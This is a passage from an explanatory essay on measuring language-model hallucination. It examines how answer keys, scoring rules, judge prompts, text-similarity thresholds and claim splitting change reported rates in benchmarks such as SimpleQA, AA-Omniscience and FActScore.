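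The averaging method can change a ranking. The overall rates weight every question equally, which puts Kimi K2.6 (9.3%) ahead of GPT-4o (12.6%) in the gridworld. Kimi gets 47.4% of the causal questions wrong, but there are relatively few of them. If each of the five categories counted equally, GPT-4o would be slightly ahead, at 13.6% to Kimi's 13.9%.

### Which source is right

Some gridworld levels contain false notice boards. Under Liu and colleagues' conflict policy, the player's own observations override written signs. A program can apply this rule perfectly, but nothing about the world makes the rule correct. In a real building, a "wet paint" sign may be better evidence than a quick look at the wall.

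The wording of a question can also change the correct answer. In a level with rising water, the prediction written on a notice board is that the water will reach a fire at step 2, but the water actually gets there at step 4. "Step 2" is correct if the question is about what the board says, but a hallucination if it is about the water. In other levels, the model learns that signposts are right 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. At 80%, a designer could reasonably accept either the sign's answer or "can't determine", and has to pick one for the answer key. This is the choice of confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state.

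In chess, Liu and colleagues sometimes added a line of standard notation that describes the position but has two pieces swapped. They treat the drawn board as correct, so a model that trusted the notation and reasoned perfectly from it would still give some wrong answers. With this line added, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0%, while GPT-4o's fell from 62.9% to 57.8%.

Accurate text can also cause errors. In one level, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors when an accurate notice board explained the rules (42.0%) than when there was no board (28.4%). That level is one of a pair with the same layout but opposite rules. In one, a gate stays open once the player has triggered it, and in the other it closes again when the trigger stops. Without the board, the model has to infer the rule from what happens. Unless it has already seen the gate respond, it doesn't have enough evidence to tell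 which rule applies, and an answer key that required a definite answer would reward a lucky guess.

### What counts as an abstention

Under Liu and colleagues' definition, only false claims are hallucinations, but the hallucination rate in their terminal results is 100% minus the accuracy. "I don't know" therefore counts as a hallucination whenever the answer key gives a definite answer. A correct answer also counts as one if the scoring rules can't parse it. Models have to reply in a fixed form, such as "idx=0250,0256", so a model that writes "the second and eighth commands in the table" may be marked wrong.

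This affects the figure of 23.1% for GPT-5.5 on uncertainty questions in the terminal. Liu and colleagues describe these as questions to which the correct response is "cannot determine", but the correct answer to both of the examples they print is "contradicted". One asks whether a saved model had learned anything from a training file. The record shows that the script counted the file's examples but never trained on them, so the answer is a definite no. A model that replied "cannot determine" would be too cautious, but it would have said nothing false about the file. The 23.1% may therefore include both unjustified claims and excessive caution, which need opposite remedies.

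At its two highest levels of reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 refused two questions about a type of cyberattack because they triggered a content policy. Liu and colleagues dropped both from those runs, which left 527 questions. If they had treated the refusals like other unanswered questions, the error rate would have been slightly higher.

### Who wrote the terminal questions

In two of the three domains, a chess engine and a gridworld program supply the answers without human or model annotation. Liu and colleagues say the same of the third domain, the terminal, but there a language model, GPT-5.4, wrote the questions and answers from the recorded commands and file changes. It also rated each question from 1 to 5 for how clear its answer was and how hard it was. Liu and colleagues kept only questions rated 5 for clarity and at least 4 for difficulty.

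Marking is still exact, because a program compares each answer with the key. But the key came from GPT-5.4, which read real files and commands and decided what followed. No program computed it from the state of the computer, the way a chess engine computes legal moves. If GPT-5.4 misread a record, the key may be wrong, and the program will then mark correct answers as errors. GPT-5.4's clarity rating doesn't protect against this, because a model that has misunderstood a record may still find its own question clear.

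The selection could also favour models that resemble the one that wrote the answer key. GPT-5.5, a later model from the same company, has the lowest error rate in the terminal. Its lead may be entirely real, because it also has the lowest error rate in the gridworld and in chess, where no model wrote the key. A sample of questions checked by people, or written by a model from another company, would help to show whether the selection favours it.

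Liu and colleagues also gave models at most 60,000 characters of each record, cutting the middle out of longer ones. If the evidence for an answer was in the part they cut, the key would still list a definite answer even though the text the model saw didn't contain one.

### A wrong inference from a visible board

Thinking has very different effects in the three domains. The table shows the overall percentage of wrong answers with thinking off and with thinking set to medium.

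| Domain | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on | Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | Claude Sonnet 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| Chess | 48.3 | 0.3 | 39.7 | 19.8 |
| Terminal | 13.6 | 5.9 | 20.8 | 17.8 |

Part of the gap between models with and without thinking comes from how much they could write. Models without thinking generally had 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) for their answers, while thinking models had about 16,000 more for their reasoning. Liu and colleagues warn that the gap in the terminal is therefore an upper bound on the difference in ability. The 256-token limit seems especially severe in chess, where one question asks for the number of captures in a sequence of up to 88 moves.

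GPT-5.5's error rate in chess fell from 48.3% to 0.3% (about one wrong answer in 350). The model received no new facts about the position, so it seems to have previously lacked the room to work out the answer. Many of the chess questions are also yes/no questions, such as whether one piece can capture another. If yes and no were equally common, random guessing would be wrong half the time. On the perception questions, GPT-4o was wrong 51.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 without thinking 47.3%. A "hallucination rate" of about 50% here means that the model does no better than guessing.

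These wrong answers are all hallucinations under Liu and colleagues' definition, because each is a false claim about the position. Huang and colleagues would probably agree, since they count a model's step from 2x = 8 to x = 3 as a hallucination. But many people would call that step an algebra mistake. If a model states that a knight can capture a pawn when it can't, it may have put the knight on the wrong square, or it may have the position right but have worked out the knight's moves incorrectly. Calling only the first error a hallucination fits the ordinary idea of seeing something that isn't there. The second is a reasoning error, like getting 17 × 24 wrong.

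The chess test can't separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Even its perception questions ask about relations between pieces, such as whether a pawn has a defender, and never which piece is on b5. A better version would first ask which pieces are on which squares, then ask for the inference. A model that names every piece correctly but gets the capture wrong has made a reasoning error, and more space to work through the problem may fix it. A model that misplaces a piece needs a clearer description of the board. Both errors may do the same damage, so a combined rate is useful for deciding whether to trust the answers, but much less useful for improving the model.

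The board doesn't determine the answer to every chess question, either. Under the en passant rule, a pawn may capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares, but only on the next move. A drawing of the board doesn't show the last move. Standard notation records this information, but Liu and colleagues leave it out in their main chess condition. In the rare position where such a capture might be possible, the engine gives a definite answer, but a model given only the board should answer that there isn't enough information.

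## Labelling short answers to factual questions

Outside simulated worlds, a list of short factual questions with an answer key comes closest to a test that can be marked exactly. For example, "The River Yarra flows through which city?" has a one-word answer, Melbourne. Such questions are still harder to mark than arithmetic, because keys contain mistakes and chatbots rarely reply in one word. One model answered in 19 words that the Yarra flows through Melbourne, which is the capital of Victoria. Several common automatic methods would label this answer a hallucination, even though all of it is true.

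### Mistakes in the key

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it, restricts the test to short answers because a long output can contain dozens of claims that may each be hard to check. The paper leaves open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones. According to Bang and colleagues, each question had to be answerable as of 2023, be difficult for leading models, and have a single answer that evidence supports and that doesn't change over time. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sets similar conditions for a later test. Wikipedia must support every answer, and a question about something that changes must include a date ("Who was the US president in 1995?").

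These conditions rule out the question about moderate drinking, but they don't prevent a question writer from recording the wrong answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) audited the answer key. They first reduced the set to 1,218 questions, partly by removing near-duplicates (119 of the originals asked when Colombian municipalities were founded). They then compared the key with the web pages the question writers had cited and with answers from models that could search the web. They dropped 145 of the 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed, and corrected other answers where they could.

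Haas and colleagues also relaxed the marking of numbers. SimpleQA instructed its judge to accept a number only if it matched the answer key to the last significant figure. For the longitude of Lilongwe, Malawi, the key is 33.7738, and Haas and colleagues accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022.

These changes raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without any change to the model. The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempts. Removing the disputed questions raised it from 54.0% to 56.5%, and replacing single numbers with ranges raised it to 58.4% on the remaining questions.

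The 12% probably overstates how often the original answer key is unreliable. When Haas and colleagues reduced the question set, they preferred questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. Those questions are more likely to have a wrong key, because a model that gives the right answer is then marked wrong. After the audit, they made the test harder again by discarding 73 questions that leading models could all answer, which lowered Gemini's score to 55.6%. If the audit missed any errors in the key, this step also made them a larger share of the test.

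The judge that compares answers with the key makes mistakes too. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's judge grade each response ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read the responses whose grades varied most. The judge was inconsistent about correct answers that included extra information, and about approximate numbers. For example, one model answered that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, where the key has 200. The judge was also inconsistent about whether a hedge counts as an answer. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model wrote that the series doesn't give an exact number. The key has 7. This reply declines to answer, but if the key is right, it also makes a false claim about the series.

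### What each label source compares

Researchers also use short-answer questions to test hallucination detectors. They have a model answer the questions, label each answer by comparing it with the answer key, and measure how well a detector predicts the labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) examined these labels in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*.

Many studies label answers by text similarity. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $n$ and the key has $m$, the usual form of the score is

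$$F = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

The studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.5. The answer about the Yarra shares one word with its one-word key, so it scores 2 / (19 + 1), or 0.1, and fails. At a threshold of 0.3, any answer longer than five words fails against a one-word key. Wrong answers can still pass. SimpleQA gives the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's date of birth as June 24, 1896. The answer "June 24, 1869" matches two words out of three and scores 0.67.

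An entailment model instead estimates whether one text follows from another, in this case whether the answer follows from the key. The word "Melbourne" doesn't imply that the city is the capital of Victoria, so a strict entailment model should reject the answer about the Yarra as well.

A judge can apply almost any criterion, depending on its instructions. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, for example, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a model's answer meant the same as the expected answer. GPT-4 didn't separately check whether the answer was true.

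Valjakka and colleagues' human annotators started from the answer key, but could consult Wikipedia and search the web about anything it didn't settle. They could also use AI tools to help check facts, but not as the sole basis for a label.

### Two criteria that give the same kind of label

Valjakka and colleagues argue that the automatic methods they reviewed measure faithfulness to the key, even when researchers want to know whether an answer is factually correct. Their two criteria amount to

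$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C(a) \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some } c \in C(a) \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is verifiable and false}$$

Here $a$ is the model's answer, $C(a)$ is the set of claims in it, and $R$ is the set of reference answers in the key. A value of 1 indicates a hallucination. $R \models c$ means the key gives sufficient evidence for claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ means the key contradicts $c$. A verifiable claim is a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, and it is false if the annotators judge it incorrect. Vague statements therefore don't count as hallucinations under the second criterion unless they contradict the key.

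| Answer to "What is the capital of France?" (key: "Paris") | Faithfulness to the key | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Passes | Passes |
| "Lyon" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | Hallucination | Passes |

Faithfulness to the answer key and factual accuracy lead to different labels only when a model gives the right answer and adds something true. Chatbots often do this, and the addition counts as unfaithful because the key contains only the answer. Faithfulness is a sensible criterion for summaries, where the source is a whole document, but with a one-word source it mostly penalises models for writing full sentences.

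### Nine hundred answers

To find out how much the choice of criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from the test sets TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and marked 44.7% of Llama's, 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's as hallucinated.

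A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed on 90.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808. This is strong agreement, but they differed on 29 answers, and at least one of them must have been wrong on each. The main results use the first annotator's labels without resolving these disagreements. Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often the annotators went beyond the key, so we don't know how often the key was insufficient.

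Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, with a kappa of 0.690, although the sample of 99 answers is small. Its answer key is also unusual, and Bang and colleagues found many apparent errors in it. For the question "Do you only own a gun for self defense?", the reference answers are that the respondent doesn't own a gun and is an artificial intelligence, which is right for a chatbot but wrong for many people. For a question about the original colours of Greek and Roman statues, the key accepts both "vibrant hues" and "natural hues".

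Seven judges then labelled the 900 answers with different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a judge had to flag any claim that the key didn't support, without using outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it had to flag only contradictions and false specific details, and a detail's absence from the key didn't count as a contradiction. The table gives the results for Mistral's 300 answers, of which the annotator marked 153 as hallucinated and passed 147. FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

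| Judge | Rate, faithfulness prompt | FP / FN | Kappa | Rate, factual-correctness prompt | FP / FN | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 144 / 0 | 0.02 | 58.7% | 40 / 17 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 117 / 2 | 0.19 | 53.7% | 32 / 24 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 72 / 19 | 0.39 | 46.3% | 23 / 37 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 28 / 18 | 0.69 | 52.3% | 24 / 20 | 0.71 |
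| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 60 / 33 | 0.38 | 35.7% | 15 / 61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 89 / 28 | 0.21 | 45.0% | 34 / 52 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3% | 65 / 43 | 0.28 | 12.7% | 2 / 117 | 0.22 |

The reported hallucination rate for the same 300 answers ranges from 12.7% to 99.0%, depending on the judge and the prompt. The annotator's figure is 51%.

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 answers, including all 153 hallucinations and 144 of the 147 answers that the annotator had passed. This shouldn't count as a failure by the judge, because its instructions were to flag everything that the key didn't support, and a short key supports very little. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed much better with the annotator, perhaps because it ignored part of its instructions and passed true additions. Valjakka and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two judges, and without human labels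 for faithfulness, they can't show which judge applied the prompt correctly.

The factual-correctness prompt worked better than the faithfulness prompt in both short and long versions, so its longer wording doesn't explain the difference. Valjakka and colleagues also wrote a short version of the factual-correctness prompt and a long version of the faithfulness prompt, then had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. Kappa was 0.71 with the short factual-correctness prompt and 0.74 with the long one, but 0.41 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 with the long one.

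A judge with a suitable prompt can still label answers badly. All seven judges correctly labelled six simple cases written to test whether they could follow the factual-correctness rules, but one of them, Llama 3 8B, then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's real answers.

The methods that don't use a judge did worse than the best judges. The strict entailment model flagged 138 of the 147 answers that the annotator had passed. ROUGE-L instead passed too many hallucinations when Valjakka and colleagues chose its threshold to match the annotator's labels as closely as possible. For Mistral's long answers, the best threshold was about 0.03, at which an answer of up to 65 words passes if it contains a one-word key anywhere. With thresholds chosen on other answers from the same model, ROUGE-L missed 81 hallucinations and wrongly flagged only 12 answers. The customary threshold of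 0.3 would flag far more correct answers, so readers can learn little from the term "ROUGE-L labels" unless they also know the threshold.

### Removing the additions

Answers that add true details may also differ from plain answers in other ways, so Valjakka and colleagues tested the effect of the additions directly. They took the 140 answers that both annotators had passed and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one to the part that answered the question. It could delete words but not add, change or reorder them. People who couldn't see the judge's labels checked the results and rejected two. In the remaining 138 pairs, the average length fell from 48 words to 16.

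With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening removed the flag from 45 answers, including the one about the Yarra, and added a flag to 4 others.

This is good evidence that true additions cause many of the false positives, at least for this judge. They don't cause all of them, since nearly a quarter of the shortened answers still failed.

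### How short a short answer has to be

Valjakka and colleagues limited the length of the models' answers, which cut off 258 of the 900 in mid-text. Of these, 192 were answers to TruthfulQA questions. The annotators and judges labelled the cut-off answers as they were.

Judges did much worse on truncated answers. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on truncated ones, while the second annotator's kappa with the first fell only from 0.83 to 0.75. Length seems to matter more than the missing endings. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on about 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens. They disagreed on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, close to the 20–23% for truncated answers.

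When answers are about a sentence long, a good judge with the right prompt comes fairly close to exact marking. When they are a paragraph long, it disagrees with the annotator on about one in five, even though the question and key are just as short. The study covers only English and three small models, so these percentages may not apply to the longer and more accurate answers of current chatbots.

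### Correcting a rate for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, it seems possible to correct the hallucination rate measured with it. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let $p$ be the true hallucination rate and $q$ the rate that the judge reports. Let $\alpha$ be the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, and $\beta$ the share of hallucinated answers that it misses. Its flags consist of the hallucinations it catches and the acceptable answers it wrongly flags:

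$$q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

The table applies this to GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral's answers, treating the annotator's labels as correct.

| | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 300 | 297 | 176 |
| $\alpha$ | 144/147 = 0.980 | 40/147 = 0.272 |
| $\beta$ | 0/153 = 0 | 17/153 = 0.111 |
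| Denominator, $1-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.020 | 0.617 |
| Corrected rate | 51% | 51% |
| Corrected rate with three more flags | 100% | 53% |
| Corrected rate with three fewer flags | 2% | 49% |

Both corrections necessarily return the annotator's 51%, because the error rates come from the same 300 answers. The correction is meant to estimate the rate for new, unlabelled answers, and the faithfulness prompt is useless for that because dividing by 0.020 multiplies any chance variation in the number of flags by 49. If the judge flagged 294 of 300 new answers, the estimated hallucination rate would be 2%, and if it flagged all 300, the estimate would be 100%. Differences of this size are common in random samples of 300 answers with a true rate of 51%.

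The denominator is the difference between the shares of hallucinated and acceptable answers that the judge flags (100% and 98%, respectively). When these shares are almost equal, a flag gives almost no information about whether an answer is hallucinated, and no formula can recover that information. With the factual-correctness prompt, the estimate for a new sample of 300 has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, including the uncertainty in the two error rates.

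Even then, the judge's error rates have to be the same on the new answers. With the same factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16 of the 186 acceptable answers from Gemma (8.6%) and missed 17 of its 114 hallucinations (14.9%). Using these error rates to correct the hallucination rate for Mistral would have given 65%, which is further from the annotator's 51% than the uncorrected 59%. Correcting a rate therefore requires a labelled sample of answers from the model under test.

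### Rankings that change with the labels

Correcting an overall rate doesn't show which individual labels are wrong. This is a bigger problem for studies of detectors, which need a label for every answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared six detectors on answers from two small models, first using ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.3, then labels from a judge, GPT-4o-mini.

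The table shows results for Mistral 7B's answers to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Rank | Judge's labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 1 | 0.678 | 2 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 2 | 0.669 | 3 |
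| Perplexity | 0.852 | 3 | 0.584 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 4 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 5 | 0.645 | 4 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 6 | 0.508 | 6 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own words, drops to fifth. Its score falls from 0.852 to 0.584, which Janiak and colleagues report as a drop of 45.9% because they divide by the lower number. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%, but perplexity's advantage over a coin toss falls by about three-quarters. The labels matter less for answers from the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, and three of the six detectors score slightly higher on average with the judge's labels.

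Much of the discrepancy comes from answer length. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores whether or not they are right, and no answer of more than 100 tokens reached 0.3. Some detectors also respond to length. Eigenscore, which compares the model's internal activity across several answers, correlates with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector that flags long answers will score well against labels that also mark long answers as wrong. Janiak and colleagues raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to as much as 0.964 by repeating sentences in the answers, without changing the content.

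They also found that the average length of a model's answers to a question predicts the judge's labels almost as well as semantic entropy does. This may be because models write more when they are making something up, as they suggest, or because judges wrongly flag some long answers for the extra material in them, as Valjakka and colleagues' results suggest.

Janiak and colleagues checked ROUGE-L and the judge against three annotators on 200 answers, including many on which the two disagreed. Both caught 96% of the hallucinations, but in this difficult sample only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% for the judge. The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas Valjakka and colleagues' annotators did not count "I am not sure" as one, so the two studies would label some identical answers differently even without any annotation errors.

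### A hallucination rate among failures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a short-answer test called AA-Omniscience. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This rate is meant to show how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined.

This differs from the rate that Bang and colleagues use, which divides wrong answers by all answered questions. The test's original paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both answered 39% of the questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. These figures imply two other defensible hallucination rates for each model. Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to 49%. Leaving partial answers aside,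 50% of Grok 4's attempts were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's.

The choice of denominator affects the current results even more. On Artificial Analysis' page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), but Carbon leads on the net score, with 54 to Fable's 46. The net score appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, Fable answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is 69% of the questions it doesn't get right. Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and the net score treats that harm as equal to the benefit of one right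 answer.

Artificial Analysis also removed questions from this version that had become too easy, and warns that most models' net scores fell as a result. Removing questions that a model answers correctly lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, because that rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly.

For the same reason, mistakes in the key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions truthfully and abstains on the other 10, but the key is wrong on 3 of the 90. Its measured hallucination rate is 3 out of 13, or 23%, even though it made no false statements.

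## Checking long answers claim by claim

Nobody can write an answer key for "Tell me about Marie Curie", because thousands of different biographies would be acceptable. Researchers instead split a long answer into claims, look for evidence on each one, and report the share that the evidence supports. How they split the answer, which claims they leave out and where they look for evidence can each change the score by tens of percentage points.

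### One paragraph, two scores

Suppose a model writes this paragraph:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel, and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. Her life is an inspiration to us all.

The chemistry prize was in 1911. The other facts are right, and the last sentence is an opinion, which many procedures discard.

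After the paragraph is split into claims, each claim has to make sense alone, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie". This step can make a true claim false. "She shared the prize with her husband" is true of Curie's physics prize, but she won the chemistry prize alone, so replacing "the prize" with "the chemistry prize" could introduce an error. A search program then finds passages about each claim, and a person or a model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of claims judged to be supported.

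| | Coarse split | Fine split |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Born in Warsaw in 1867 | Born in Warsaw; born in 1867 |
| Physics prize | Won it in 1903 with her husband, Pierre, and Becquerel | Won it; won it in 1903; shared it with Pierre; shared it with Becquerel; Pierre was her husband |
| Chemistry prize | Won it in 1910 (false) | Won it; won it in 1910 (false) |
| Supported claims | 2 of 3 (67%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

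Both splits are reasonable, but the fine one counts many more true claims alongside the wrong date. The split can also affect how models compare. If another model gave the right date for the prize but wrote that Curie was born in Kraków in 1876, it would also score 67% with the coarse split, but 78% with the fine one.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tested several splitting methods on the same set of biographies and found that the number of claims and the scores both varied with the method. With one method, only 86% of the claims followed from the text they came from. The rest were the splitter's mistakes, which a checker could wrongly count as errors by the model that wrote the biography. The paper recommends removing such claims before checking.

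*DnDScore* (2024) reports an average score of 33% with an established splitting method, which produced about 43 claims per paragraph. The average rose to 61.5% when the text was first rewritten to stand alone and the checker saw this version alongside each claim. Both the splitting and the checking changed, so we can't attribute the whole increase to either.

Belikova and Rykov suggest converting the verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences, which makes results less dependent on how the text is split into claims. Both splits of the Curie paragraph then give the same result, that one of the two factual sentences contains an error. But this loses a lot of detail, since that sentence also contains several true claims.

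### FActScore and SAFE

The method became popular with Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected lists of claims that a model had drafted, and a second group labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in a biography $y$, and $C$ is the source, the score is

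$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the labels for the three systems. They worked from finished lists of claims, so these figures don't include disagreements about how to split a biography into claims.

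Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, which lowers the scores. By my calculation from the published label shares, leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Other irrelevant claims depended on an earlier false one, so removing all irrelevant claims would also leave out some consequences of real errors.

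Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for annotation, so they also automated the procedure. One model splits each sentence into claims. A search program finds five Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model uses them to judge whether the claim is true or false. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%, meaning the automatic score was within two percentage points of the annotators' score. In this comparison, a true claim marked false cancels out a false claim marked true.

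In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) had openly available models check claims that annotators had already labelled. With Qwen as the checker, InstructGPT scored 42.8%, almost exactly the annotators' figure, but PerplexityAI scored 52.6%, 19 points below theirs. A checker that gives the right overall score for one system may therefore be badly wrong about another. Valjakka and colleagues' judges had the same problem on short answers.

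Lage and Ostermann also compared three complete automatic procedures on the same biographies by ten models. GPT-4 scored 73%, 60% and 50%, respectively. The three sets of scores correlate above 0.99, and the order of the models is nearly the same in each, although ChatGPT is slightly ahead of GPT-4 in one. This is reassuring for comparing strong models with weak ones. It doesn't show that the method can separate two models a few points apart, because the ten models range from 17% to 73% in the first procedure, and a wide range makes a high correlation easy to get.

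*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. For each claim, a model writes up to five search queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then gives a verdict. Google Search covers far more topics, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HalluHard* that SAFE uses only the short extracts on the results page. If the evidence is in a table or footnote on the linked page, SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported.

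### What "not supported" includes

PerplexityAI's score surprised Min and colleagues, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page should have scored 100%. They examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that had been labeled unsupported and found several reasons for the label.

| Reason | Claims, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts the claim | 13 |
| The claim is missing from pages that should mention it | 7 |
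| The claim is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| The claim is irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 1 |

Wikipedia therefore directly contradicted fewer than half of them. For example, one claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His page doesn't mention any donations, but actors often make them and encyclopedias often leave them out. Another claim placed Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentions this, which is stronger evidence against the claim because a film's page normally lists its main cast. When the annotators made mistakes, they mostly missed support that was in Wikipedia. For example, the page for the newspaper *Românul* supported a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked there, but his own page didn't.

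Thirty claims from one system can give only rough proportions. Min and colleagues define the score relative to a source that users trust, and they don't equate "not supported" with "false". They assume that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. They chose biographies because these assumptions hold fairly well there.

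ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues relate this drop to how often the people appear in training text, which is plausible. Thin Wikipedia coverage may also explain part of it. Obscure people probably have shorter pages, so more of the true claims about them would lack support. PerplexityAI's scores also fell sharply, even though it could look people up.

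### Which claims to check

The biographies mostly avoided opinions and advice, which are common in other long answers. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, quotes its definition: a verifiable claim describes a single event or state, includes the details needed to identify it, and can be checked against reliable sources. This excludes statements like "Her life is an inspiration to us all". It also excludes many vague statements, so a model can reduce the number of its claims that are checked by being less specific.

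FActScore also favours short, safe answers, because it measures only precision, the share of claims that are supported. VeriScore adds a measure of how much an answer covers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, defines precision as $P = S/|A|$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $|A|$ the number of claims extracted. Recall compares $S$ with $K$, the median number of supported claims in all the tested models' answers to that kind of task. The two are combined as

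$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose $K$ is 30. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 9/30, or 0.3, and an $F_1$ of 0.45. An answer with 24 supported claims out of 32 has a higher $F_1$, 0.77, even though it contains eight unsupported claims and the first answer contains one. Because $K$ is a median over the tested models, adding models that write longer answers to the comparison can lower the score of an answer that hasn't changed.

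Song and colleagues tested 16 models and found that a model's score on one task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily correlate with its score on another. Methods also have to change with the subject. *MedScore* (2025) adapts claim splitting to medical answers and compares its way of splitting with those of FActScore and VeriScore, using the same checking method for each. It also found that the choice of checking method greatly changes the score.

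### Checking the model's own citations

All of these methods accept support from anywhere in their source. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues instead instruct models to cite a source for each factual claim, and then check the claim against that source. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

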